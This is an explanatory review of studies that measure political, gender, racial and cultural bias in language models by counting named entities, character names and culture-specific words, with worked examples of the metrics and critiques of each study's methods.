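In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Bang, Chen and colleagues combined entity counts with target sentiment. They asked 11 open models for headlines on ten policy issues, such as immigration and gun control, and four events or disputes, such as the war in Ukraine. The prompt requested ten news headlines about the topic and didn't mention a side. Each model wrote 1,000 headlines per topic, 154,000 in total. The models, which include Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna, are long superseded, so the findings are useful mainly as a demonstration of the method.

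For each topic, the researchers listed the ten entities that each model mentioned most and compared the counts with the average across all 11 models. On same-sex marriage, the smaller Llama 2 model mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as average, in headlines such as "Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Same-Sex Marriage Nationwide". The larger Yi model, from China, mentioned the court, the US and Australia much less often than average. The models clearly differ in emphasis, but it would be hard to call either biased on this evidence, because a Supreme Court ruling did legalise same-sex marriage across the United States, and other countries legalised it in other ways.

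Models that the researchers had separately classified as opposing the death penalty, including Mistral and Solar, often mentioned Pope Francis in their headlines and described him as calling for abolition, which fits their stance. The same models also often mentioned the families of murder victims. Those mentions are harder to interpret without reading the headlines, because both supporters and opponents of executions invoke the families.

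"US" was among a model's ten most mentioned entities 27% of the time, even though most of the topics weren't specific to any country. On immigration, "US" was the most mentioned entity for most models, and Donald Trump was in the top ten for all but two. The 27% understates the focus on the United States because the researchers counted American states and politicians separately. Comparing each model with the average would have largely hidden this pattern, because most of the models shared it.

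One likely cause is the text used to train models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that a few countries, such as the United States and France, appear in this text far more often than most others.

Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, gave prominence to the United Arab Emirates on nine of the 14 topics (64%). Of the three models compared in detail on same-sex marriage, only Jais had the UAE among its top ten entities, and the sentiment classifier rated its tone towards the country as neutral. But one sample headline, "UAE legalizes same-sex marriage, becoming first Gulf state to do so", is false. It still counts as an ordinary mention in both the entity count and the tone score. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider how invented facts affect the measurement.

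Their lists also show the effect of incomplete merging. "US" and "50 States" are separate entries, as are "LGBTQ" and "LGBTQ+", which splits counts that might belong together. Some entries, such as "Same Sex Marriage Ban" and "International Perspectives", aren't names. The negative tone towards "Same Sex Marriage Ban" in headlines by Jais and Yi is informative, but it concerns a policy rather than a person or organisation.

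### Headlines in Pakistani languages

Nadeem and colleagues adapted the method for Pakistan. They had Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4 write headlines in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi about 11 topics, including blasphemy laws and the rights of religious minorities. For each topic, they requested 1,000 headlines supporting a proposition and 1,000 opposing it from each model in each language. That makes 440,000 headlines, although the paper reports about 444,000. The entity analysis covers only the Urdu headlines, which would be about 88,000.

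The researchers found that, on the rights of religious minorities, models with more authoritarian scores on the Political Compass Test emphasised the state and its institutions. Their top entities included Pakistan, the Supreme Court and regional bodies. Models with more libertarian scores named a wider range of entities, including some connected with the experience of minorities in particular regions. The researchers interpret this as a link between a model's political leaning and the actors it names.

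The evidence for this link is weak. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and a headline about minority rights in Pakistan is likely to name the country and its highest court whatever the model's political leaning. The top entities also include the ordinary words "rights" and "law", so the software labelled some words that aren't names.

It is unclear which NER model the study used. The researchers name multilingual BERT when describing their method, but mDeBERTa, which they also used to classify stances, when describing their experiments. The version of multilingual BERT they cite is a general-purpose model that needs further training before it can label names. Anyone repeating the study would first have to find out which model was used, because two NER models can produce different top-ten lists from the same headlines. The researchers also say that their entity and sentiment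 tools were trained mainly on English, which may make them less accurate in Urdu.

Headlines in favour of minority rights were mostly positive in tone, and headlines against them were more divided. But the prompts had told the models which side to take, so these results show how the models follow an instruction, not how they would write about minorities without one.

### Who gets mentioned before an election

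Damião and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot questions that voters might ask, such as "What is the best European party?", and entered similar queries into four search engines. They did this in the week before the European elections of June 2024 and the week before the American presidential election that November. They collected 205 chatbot answers, 128 of them about the European elections, and 4,358 pages of search results.

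One study of ChatGPT grouped European parties into five political families and compared each family's share of mentions with four baselines: equal shares, opinion polls, the previous election and coverage in popular news outlets. The radical right's share was above the first three baselines but not above its share of news coverage. The Greens' share was also above most of the baselines. Whether the result for the radical right counts as bias depends on whether a chatbot should mention parties in proportion to their votes or to their news value.

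For Google, the choice of baseline changed the size of the gap but not its direction. The radical right's share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous result and 17 above its share of news coverage.

These figures also depend on how the researchers grouped the parties and which ones they counted. The "radical right" family included regionalist and religious parties, while the "mainstream right" consisted of conservatives, liberals and Christian Democrats. The researchers counted only parties that had held seats in the outgoing parliament, so a new party would have scored zero however often ChatGPT named it.

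Most earlier studies used questionnaires and placed ChatGPT on the left. Both results can be true, because a party's name can appear in a warning against it, and Damião and colleagues didn't measure tone. The models in this study are also out of date, and ChatGPT had no web access, which could greatly affect its answers about a current election.

### Praise, blame or relevance

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model describes the people it names. It compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the Grok model from Elon Musk's company xAI, by converting articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories into networks showing who did what to whom. The networks were largely the same, but for some topics, Grokipedia's opening sections differed from Wikipedia's in how much they used the language of praise and conflict.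 Counting named entities alone would have missed most of this difference.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) used a classifier to score biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's biographies placed liberals further to the left and conservatives further to the right than Wikipedia's did. The study found no evidence that Grokipedia favoured politicians Musk had supported. One possible explanation is that the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. An average over all the biographies could then look balanced even if each one was slanted.

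However, the classifier can't distinguish text that takes a political side from text that describes one. A biography that accurately reports a senator's votes against abortion will contain conservative language, and the scores tracked the politicians' positions even on Wikipedia. The study concludes that only sentence-by-sentence annotation can make this distinction.

Target sentiment has the same weakness. "Prosecutors charged Hale with fraud" may be labelled negative even if it only states a fact. To decide whether 300 mentions of Hale show favouritism, hostility or ordinary reporting, a researcher has to read a sample of them and check the facts. It also helps to compare them with mentions of someone in a similar position, such as another senator facing similar charges.

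### Names that never appear

To find out who is missing from a text, a researcher needs to compare the entities in it with a reference list of who could have appeared. When a model summarises a document, the entities in the document can serve as that list. If an article quotes five witnesses and the summary names three of them, the summary's coverage is 3/5 = 0.60, and the researcher can check whether the two missing witnesses were on the same side.

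An open-ended request has no such document. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, set out what a researcher must specify before describing an omission as erasure, meaning a harmful kind of neglect:

- who or what is missing
- which text the researcher is examining
- what information the text should reflect
- what a better alternative would look like
- how the text gives the target less emphasis than the alternative does
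- which unjust or otherwise undesirable pattern the omission repeats

For example, it would be unreasonable to accuse a summary of erasing people's nationalities if the original document never mentioned them.

*Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023) turned one version of this idea into a formula. It compares the probability that a model gives to each country's name, p(x), with a baseline share, p_true(x), here based on the number of English speakers in each country. A country counts as erased if

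p_true(x) / p(x) > r

where the researcher chooses the threshold r. With r = 3, a country with 6% of the world's English speakers counts as erased if the model gives it a probability below 2%. In the paper's main illustration, seven countries met this condition. Raising the threshold shortens the list, so the number of erased countries means little without it.

The reference list has to include entities that are never mentioned. *AtlasNLP* (2026), which maps the countries represented in language datasets, starts from a fixed list of 197 countries and territories and converts alternative spellings to one standard name. Its core collection has explicit records for 158 of them, and the other 39 remain in the analysis as zeros. A list built only from the countries found in the data would have omitted those 39.

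However, a count of zero in a small sample is weak evidence that a model never mentions a country. If a country appears in none of 100 independent responses, the model might still mention it in up to about 3% of responses. With 1,000 responses, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

The reference list can itself have gaps. Hadad and colleagues in effect used Wikipedia's article titles as a reference list and checked which ones Grokipedia included soon after its launch in October 2025. With other features held constant, the estimated chance of inclusion was 0.5% for Wikipedia's least-viewed pages and 83% for its most-viewed. But a scientist or minority-language poet without a Wikipedia article wouldn't appear in the comparison.

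Researchers can avoid the problem of missing names by choosing the names themselves. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, selected 3,991 political figures and asked 19 models to describe each one, in up to six languages. They checked the descriptions against Wikipedia to confirm that the model had described the right person. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated the writer's attitude towards the person on a five-point scale. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

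This design gives an obscure activist as many descriptions as a president, so the tone scores don't depend on whom a model happens to mention. But it can't show whom a model would mention without being asked. Because each model rated its own text, a difference between two models could come from how they describe people or from how they rate descriptions. Having one grader model rate all the descriptions would remove the second possibility, but that grader's bias would then affect every score.

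## Measuring gender and racial bias through the names of characters and users

Researchers also use names in two ways to study how a model treats social groups. One is to ask for a story without specifying anyone's gender or race, then infer both from the characters' names and pronouns. This measures whom the model writes about when nobody tells it whom to include. The other is to tell the model the user's name, repeat the request under a different name and compare the replies, which measures whether people get different answers because of their names.

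### Inferring gender and race

English usually marks a character's gender with pronouns, titles such as "Ms" and words such as "sister". Researchers use coreference resolution to link these words to the characters, then count the characters of each gender.

Race is harder to measure than gender, because English has no racial pronouns and short stories rarely state a character's race, so researchers infer it from statistics about real people's names. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues did this for half a million stories. The paper is a later version of the preprint *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), whose title refers to harms that arise when users leave the model free to choose.

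For each first name, they calculated a racial likelihood:

ℓ(race, name) = people with the name who identify with the race / all people with the name

The figures came mainly from Florida's voter registration records, which cover 27.4 million people and 447,170 different first names. In these records, 88.0% of people named John are White, 72.3% of people named Maria are Hispanic and 73.4% of people named Jamal are Black. The records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander voters, so the researchers estimated the likelihoods for these two groups from the names and countries of people on Wikipedia.

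Each character then counts fractionally. A character named Maria adds 0.723 to the Hispanic total and a combined 0.277 to the totals for the other groups. Assigning every name to its most common group instead would count every Black or Hispanic John as White.

A fictional character named John has no race unless the text gives him one, so the method measures the race American readers might associate with his name.

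### The representation ratio

The representation ratio compares a group's share of the characters with its share of a reference population:

R = p(group) / p*(group)

where p is the share in the output and p* is the share in the reference population. A ratio of 1 means that the shares match, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the group appears half as often as its population share would predict.

Suppose a model writes 100 stories, with 90 main characters named John and 10 named Maria. Assume that 5% of Johns and 72% of Marias are Hispanic. The fractional count is 90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.72 = 11.7, so p is 0.117. If Hispanic people make up 19% of the population, the ratio is 0.117 / 0.19 = 0.62.

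If all 100 characters were named John, the ratio would still be 0.05 / 0.19 = 0.26. Fractional counting almost never gives a ratio of zero, so a model can get a ratio of 0.26 even if it avoids every typically Hispanic name.

The name statistics and the reference population should also match in racial makeup. White people make up 63.87% of the Florida records but 59.30% of the Census figures that Shieh and colleagues cite, so a model that drew names at random from the Florida records would score about 1.08 for White characters instead of 1. This comparison doesn't settle whether fiction should match the population.

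### Half a million stories about learning, labour and love

Shieh and colleagues wrote 50 story scenarios: 15 about students in different school subjects ("learning"), 15 about occupations ("labour") and 20 about partners, friends and siblings ("love"). Each scenario had a neutral version, such as "an American student who excels in science class", and a version with a difference in power, such as "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". Between August and November 2023, they collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each of five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2), for a total of 500,000.

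White characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of characters in the neutral stories, depending on the model and domain. Their median representation ratio across the models was 1.25 in learning and 1.34 in labour. The median ratios for the other racial groups ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in labour. Female characters were slightly overrepresented, with a ratio of 1.07, while characters with nonbinary pronouns had a ratio of 0.10. Fewer than 3% of the romantic couples were not a man and a woman.

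The mismatch between the Florida records and the Census can explain only a small part of the excess of White characters. The models' frequent use of a few names probably matters more. In the 75,000 neutral stories about students, "Sarah" appeared 11,699 times and "Maria" 550 times. The ratio for a race can therefore depend heavily on one or two names.

### Star students and struggling students

When a story has a dominant character and a subordinate one who needs help, researchers can also measure how often each group gets each role. Shieh and colleagues define the subordination ratio as a group's share of the subordinate characters divided by its share of the dominant ones. A ratio above 1 means that the group makes up a larger share of the subordinate characters than of the dominant ones.

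The table shows how often six names appeared in the stories about students, for all five models combined. The last column gives the ratio of struggling students to star students.

| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
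| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | undefined |

Some patterns appear only when race and gender are considered together. Asian women had a ratio of 0.45 in the stories about students, meaning they were more often the stars, but 3.75 in the stories about work. Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 in the stories about students and no clear tendency in those about work.

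The paper's abstract describes the models as "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate characters from minority groups. The largest figures come from a stricter calculation that keeps only names whose racial likelihood is above a threshold, repeats the comparison for every threshold from 1% to 100%, and takes the median. For Hispanic male students in Claude 2.0's stories, the median was 1,309.

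The direction of the result is convincing, but the exact multipliers are unreliable because the number of dominant characters is close to zero. Ahmed was never a star student, so his ratio is undefined unless the researcher adjusts the counts. A common adjustment is to add one to each count, which gives 135 / 1 = 135. If the researchers had collected twice as many stories and found the same pattern, the ratio would have been 269 / 1 = 269, even though the model's behaviour was the same.

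The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. In the paper's printed examples, the word "American" describes only the more powerful character, which could suggest that the other one is foreign. Many stories did make that other character foreign. In one by ChatGPT 4, Ahmed is a student from Cairo who struggles with English. In one by Claude 2.0, John is the star of his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing her native language. Shieh and colleagues see this as the stereotype of the "perpetual foreigner". Even if the prompt does suggest a foreigner, that wouldn't explain why Maria struggles with Spanish. Shieh and colleagues could test how much the wording matters by applying "American" to both characters or to neither.

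First names are nearly useless for finding Native American characters, because few are distinctive enough. Names with a Native American likelihood above 10% were rare or absent in the stories. The researchers therefore searched for words such as "Inuit" and read the stories that contained them. In 12 of 13 stories with an Inuit character, that character was a sick patient. Of the 19 stories in which a character described as Native American had the dominant role, 18 were about teaching an old craft or hobby, such as making dreamcatchers.

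### When the main character is a bear

All five models in that study are now several generations old. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with stories about talking animals. They suspected that developers had paid less attention to gender stereotypes about animals than to those about doctors and flight attendants. Each prompt began with a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river'" and asked the model to continue in up to three sentences. They varied the animal, the place and the randomness of the output, and collected 23,800 stories from six models.

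They used a coreference program to find the pronouns for the animal. It performed well on 200 stories that they had labelled by hand, with an average F1 score of 0.95. (This score combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 1.)

Overall, 40.6% of the animals were male and 2.2% were female. The other 57.2% had no gender, because the model wrote "it" or kept repeating a phrase such as "the pig". The researchers compared these results with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out the animals without a gender.

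| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

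Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write about a female animal. But the people wrote only about a river, while the models also wrote about farms, kitchens and stores. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male, compared with 13.4% and 39.8% in the human survey. The representation ratios are therefore 2.8 / 13.4 = 0.21 for female animals and 31.6 / 39.8 = 0.79 for male ones. Male animals made up a smaller share of the models' river stories than of people's, and female animals a much smaller share.

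Finkley and colleagues conclude that training a model to be neutral can help erase women from its fiction. They are right that neutral language can conceal an imbalance, since an auditor who checked only whether the river stories had too many male characters would have found nothing wrong. But the differences between models don't suggest that neutrality causes the imbalance. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, yet the female share of its gendered animals was close to the human figure, while GPT-5.1 avoided it least often and made nearly all its gendered animals male.

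The survey isn't an ideal standard either. Its participants were volunteers recruited from the readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, and when they gave an animal a gender, they chose male three-quarters of the time.

### Asking for diversity changes the result

The lack of diversity that Shieh and colleagues found may not appear when a prompt mentions ethnicity. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo for stories about people in 25 groups of occupations. Each prompt requested 24 stories and told the model to give each one an ethnicity and a gender.

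For all three models, 51.5% of the characters were women. Characters of Asian or Pacific Islander descent were the most overrepresented, particularly in science, healthcare and management, while characters of African and Hispanic descent were underrepresented. Shieh and colleagues had found mostly White characters, with Asian characters the fourth most common group. The two studies tested different models, but much of the contrast probably comes from the prompts. A prompt that mentions ethnicity encourages variety, and a model that writes 24 stories in one reply can balance the characters as it goes. A near-even split between men and women in such a list is therefore weak evidence of what 24 separate users would get.

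Dimgba and colleagues measured imbalance with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |observed share − target share|

which is 0 when the shares match the target and approaches 1 as they diverge. Their target was 25% for each of four ethnic groups. Suppose the observed shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, and half their sum is 20 points, so the TVD is 0.20. This means that a fifth of the characters would have to change group to reach the target. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's distance was 0.235.

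The target affects which groups count as underrepresented. In one list of stories about architects and engineers generated by o4-mini, a newer model, 17% of the characters were of African descent. This is below the 25% target but above the 13.6% share of African Americans in the US population.

The researchers treated characters from the United States as White unless the story described them otherwise, and grouped people of Middle Eastern origin with Asians. Shieh and colleagues gave Middle Eastern and North African characters their own category, so the two studies' figures for Asian characters aren't directly comparable.

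### Giving the user a name

A chatbot may have a user's name stored from an earlier conversation or from the user's profile. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of its users' chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the name affected the answers. In the paper, "first-person fairness" means fairness towards the user, as opposed to fairness towards, say, a job applicant whom the chatbot assesses.

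The study, by researchers at OpenAI, used about 1.1 million real opening messages from ChatGPT subscribers. The researchers sorted these into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. They generated new replies to each message as if users with different names had sent it, choosing names that Americans associate with women or men, or with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. They used only the opening message because a different first reply might have changed what the user said next.

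One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering, and ChatGPT gave a different mix of the two to a user named Ashley than to one named Anthony. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared.

A grader model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of replies. The researchers initially told it which group had received each reply, but it labelled almost every difference as a harmful stereotype, often even when they swapped the groups. They therefore hid this information and asked it whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which reply would go to whom.

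Chatbots vary their replies, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. To allow for this, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones:

H = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

Suppose women get education projects 60% of the time and men get them 30% of the time. A random pair of one woman and one man matches the stereotype (education for the woman, engineering for the man) in 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of cases and reverses it in 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, so the net rate is 30%. If both groups got education projects half the time, each kind of pair would occur in 25% of cases and the net rate would be zero.

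In a random sample of English messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for each of the six OpenAI models. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates. On story-writing requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The average is low partly because many requests, such as adding numbers, leave little room for a stereotype, and it would hide a problem that was common in one kind of task. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly between groups.

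They also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Rates of harmful gender stereotypes were roughly three to 12 times higher in these early versions than in the finished models. For example, an early version of GPT-4o-mini treated "44:4" as a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa and as a reference to chromosomes and genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. For both users, the finished model divided 44 by 4 and answered 11.

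Some differences the grader detected weren't clearly harmful. For example, stories for users with female names were slightly more likely to have a female main character, which some of those users may like. OpenAI has continued to use the test, and its report on the safety of GPT-5.5 includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

### Agreement between the grader and people

The stereotype rates depend on the grader's judgements. To check these, Eloundou and colleagues had a varied group of paid raters rate pairs of replies to public messages. The gender check used 50 pairs. For race, each comparison had equal numbers of raters from the two groups being compared. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the grader's scores rose and fell exactly with the average human score.

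| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Pairs where both leaned the same way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The last column exaggerates the disagreement, because a difference in sign hardly matters when both scores are close to zero. The correlations are more informative. They support the gender results, but the grader may have missed stereotypes about Hispanic users that people would recognise, or reported ones they wouldn't. If the Hispanic comparison also used 50 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.57. The study generally found lower rates of harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, and part of that difference could come from the grader.

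Eloundou and colleagues repeated the check with graders from other companies and concluded that these didn't agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. This is true of three of the four comparisons, but for Hispanic and White users, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reached a correlation of 0.69, twice that of GPT-4o. It also did almost as well as GPT-4o on gender. A researcher studying racial stereotypes would have had good reason to try that grader.

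### What else a name suggests

Changing a user's name from Emily to Lakisha may change the user's apparent age and the name's popularity as well as the user's apparent race. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill in a blank in a sentence with one of two American first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, more typical of White people and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. If a researcher's list of Black names consists mainly of rare names from the 1990s and the list of White names consists of common ones from the 1950s, a difference in how a model responds to the two lists could be mostly due to age and popularity.

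Social class creates the same problem, because parents' income and education influence the names they choose. Using more names reduces the effect of one or two with unusual associations, but it doesn't help if most names on one list suggest poorer families than most on the other. The researcher then has to match the lists on class, or at least compare names from the same racial group that suggest different classes.

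Most of the available name statistics are American, and even within the United States they vary by region. Florida has many elderly residents and a large population of Cuban origin, so likelihoods based on its records may be wrong for names that are common among young people or Mexican Americans. Outside the country, the likelihoods can be badly wrong. A Maria in a story set in Rome is probably Italian, but using the Florida records would still add 0.72 to the count of Hispanic characters.

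Eloundou and colleagues and Dimgba and colleagues coded gender as male or female, which leaves out nonbinary people. Shieh and colleagues added a nonbinary category based on pronouns such as "they". Their method correctly counts a transgender woman called "she" as a woman, but because it can't identify her as transgender, it can't measure how often transgender people appear. Neutral pronouns also don't always indicate nonbinary characters, since the neutral pronoun in the animal stories was nearly always "it".

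Another limitation of the user procedure is that it changes only the name in a message, while real users from different groups may also differ in what they ask and how they write. A chatbot could therefore treat every name identically and still serve some groups worse. For example, Eloundou and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to people with limited English.

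## Measuring cultural and religious bias through culture-specific entities and word associations

Words for dishes, drinks, clothes, towns and places of worship point to a culture, just as first names do. A model writing in Arabic, for example, has to choose among dishes and drinks from different cultures when it describes a meal. Researchers can list such words, label each one with a culture, and see which culture's words a model favours.

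### Listing Arab and Western entities

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built a list of culture-specific entities for Arabic that later studies have extended. The title refers to model completions that included alcohol even though the Arabic prompt mentioned Islamic prayer. In the Arab world, going for a drink usually means coffee or tea.

The list contains 20,368 entities of eight types: personal names, food, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. Some are ordinary nouns, such as the names of dishes, which most named-entity recognition software would ignore. For cities, authors and clubs, the researchers used Wikidata, a public database that usually records the country. Wikidata had few Arabic entries for food, drinks and clothing, so they also searched Arabic web pages for phrases that tend to come before a given type of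 entity, such as "sister named" before a personal name, and collected the one or two words that followed. They filtered the resulting 5,000 to 10,000 candidates per type by hand. Two native speakers then labelled the candidates as Arab, Western, from another culture, not specific to a culture, or not an entity.

The two annotators rarely disagreed, but they were applying the researchers' definitions. "Western" means Western Europe and North America, every mosque counts as Arab, and every church counts as Western. An Egyptian church therefore can't be listed as Arab, even though Egypt has millions of Christians.

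For sentences to put the entities in, the researchers took 628 posts from the social network X and replaced the original entity in each with a blank. In 250 of them, only an Arab entity makes sense, as when the writer praises their own Arab cooking and says "today I made" followed by the blank. The other 378 suit either culture.

### The Cultural Bias Score

For each sentence, the researchers pair every Arab entity with every Western entity of the same type and check which one the model considers more probable in the blank. The Cultural Bias Score is

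CBS = pairs in which the Western entity is more probable / all pairs

Suppose a model gives the Arab dishes maqluba and kabsa probabilities of 40 and 10 in a million, and lasagne and hamburger 20 and 5 in a million. The Western dish is more probable in only one of the four Arab-Western pairs, lasagne and kabsa, so the score is 25%. In a sentence about Arab cooking, the score should be close to zero.

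The table shows the average scores of five of the models tested.

| Model | Sentences that need an Arab entity | Sentences that suit either culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 63.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (multilingual) | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Jais (Arabic and English) | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| ARBERT (Arabic only) | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| AraGPT2, large (Arabic only) | 45.5% | 46.1% |

Naous and colleagues conclude that the models prefer Western entities. This fairly describes BLOOM and GPT-3.5, but the Arabic-only models in the table score slightly below 50%, which is about what a model that ignored culture would score if the entities on the two lists were otherwise equally probable. The similarity between the two columns is more striking, because it shows that specifying in the prompt that the meal was Arab hardly affected which dishes the models assigned high probability.

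Only the first column has a clear baseline, because a Western dish there would be a mistake. For the second, the researchers point out that an Arabic speaker living abroad might want a model to reflect the local culture.

Adding a label meaning "Arab" to the start of the prompt made little difference, but adding a few examples of Arab entities lowered the score of most models. The researchers also calculated the score for several collections of Arabic text used in training. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western, largely because many of its articles are about Western subjects, while local news and posts on X were the least Western.

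Calculating the score requires the model's probability for a word that the researcher chooses. OpenAI's interface didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-4, so the researchers couldn't score that model. For such a model, a researcher has to generate text and count the entities that appear.

### Stories, sentiment and name detection

To look for stereotypes, the researchers asked models, in Arabic, for a story about a character with each name on the list. They then used an odds ratio to compare the adjectives in stories about Arab and Western names. If "wealthy" made up 30 of 10,030 adjectives in the stories about Western names and 10 of 10,010 in those about Arab names, its odds ratio would be (30/10,000) / (10/10,000) = 3.

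The researchers looked for stereotypes among the 50 adjectives with the highest ratios and the 50 with the lowest. "Poor" was more typical of the stories with Arab names, many of which began with the character's birth into "a poor and modest family". "Wealthy" was more typical of stories about men with Western names, but not of stories about women with Western names. This analysis shows that the stereotypes exist, but not what share of the stories contain them.

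They also put Arab and Western entities into the same sentences and asked models to label the tone. Nearly all the models wrongly chose "negative" more often when the entity was Arab. Most models were also better at finding Western names in a sentence than Arab ones. The gap was around 5 points on the 100-point F1 scale for people's names and up to 20 points for places. A researcher who used such a model to count the people and places named in Arabic text would therefore undercount Arab places, and could mistake the model's error for a bias in the text.

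### Newer models and other languages

In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) expanded the list to 58,086 entities and translated everything into English. They gave models a paragraph and asked them to extract the entity it mentioned. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 got it right.

| Entity | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
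| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Football clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

The 15-point gap for places almost disappears in English. If the model simply knew less about Arab places, it should have struggled in both languages. Naous and Xu trace part of the problem to Arabic words with more than one meaning. The name of the dish "maqluba", for instance, is also the adjective for "flipped", whereas "lasagne" has only one meaning. Models did worse on Arab entities whose names appeared more than a million times in a large collection of web text, and many of these names were also everyday words. The consequences for an Arabic speaker are the same whatever the cause, but better coverage of Arab culture in the training text might not solve the problem.

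Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, applied the method to nine Asian languages, including Chinese, Korean, Urdu and Hindi, with 19,530 entities. They tested the open models Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse. In sentences that needed an Asian entity, the models gave the Western one a higher probability in, usually, 30–40% of pairs. That share was only slightly higher in neutral sentences, as it was in Arabic. Qwen, a Chinese model, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

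These scores are lower than the 2023 scores, but that doesn't show that models have improved. The studies used different languages and different ways of scoring words that a model splits into several pieces. The Arabic study averaged the probabilities of the pieces, while *Camellia* multiplied them, which puts long words at a disadvantage. If Western names tend to be longer than local ones when written in an Asian script, multiplying would lower the score.

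The sentiment results also changed. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western entities with negative sentiment, and Qwen often linked Asian ones with positive sentiment, especially in Indian languages. The 2023 bias against Arab entities therefore doesn't reflect a general rule that models link non-Western cultures with more negative sentiment.

### One plot for 236 countries

Counting entities can also make a model look more culturally varied than it is. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, or 11,800 in total. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country or territory. They included "potential" because without it the model had often summarised existing novels. In later trials without the word, the model also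 wrote most stories in the country's own language instead of English.

The researchers counted words with software and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the main characters' names and summarise the plots. Rettberg then read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, along with samples from many other countries, and noted recurring events.

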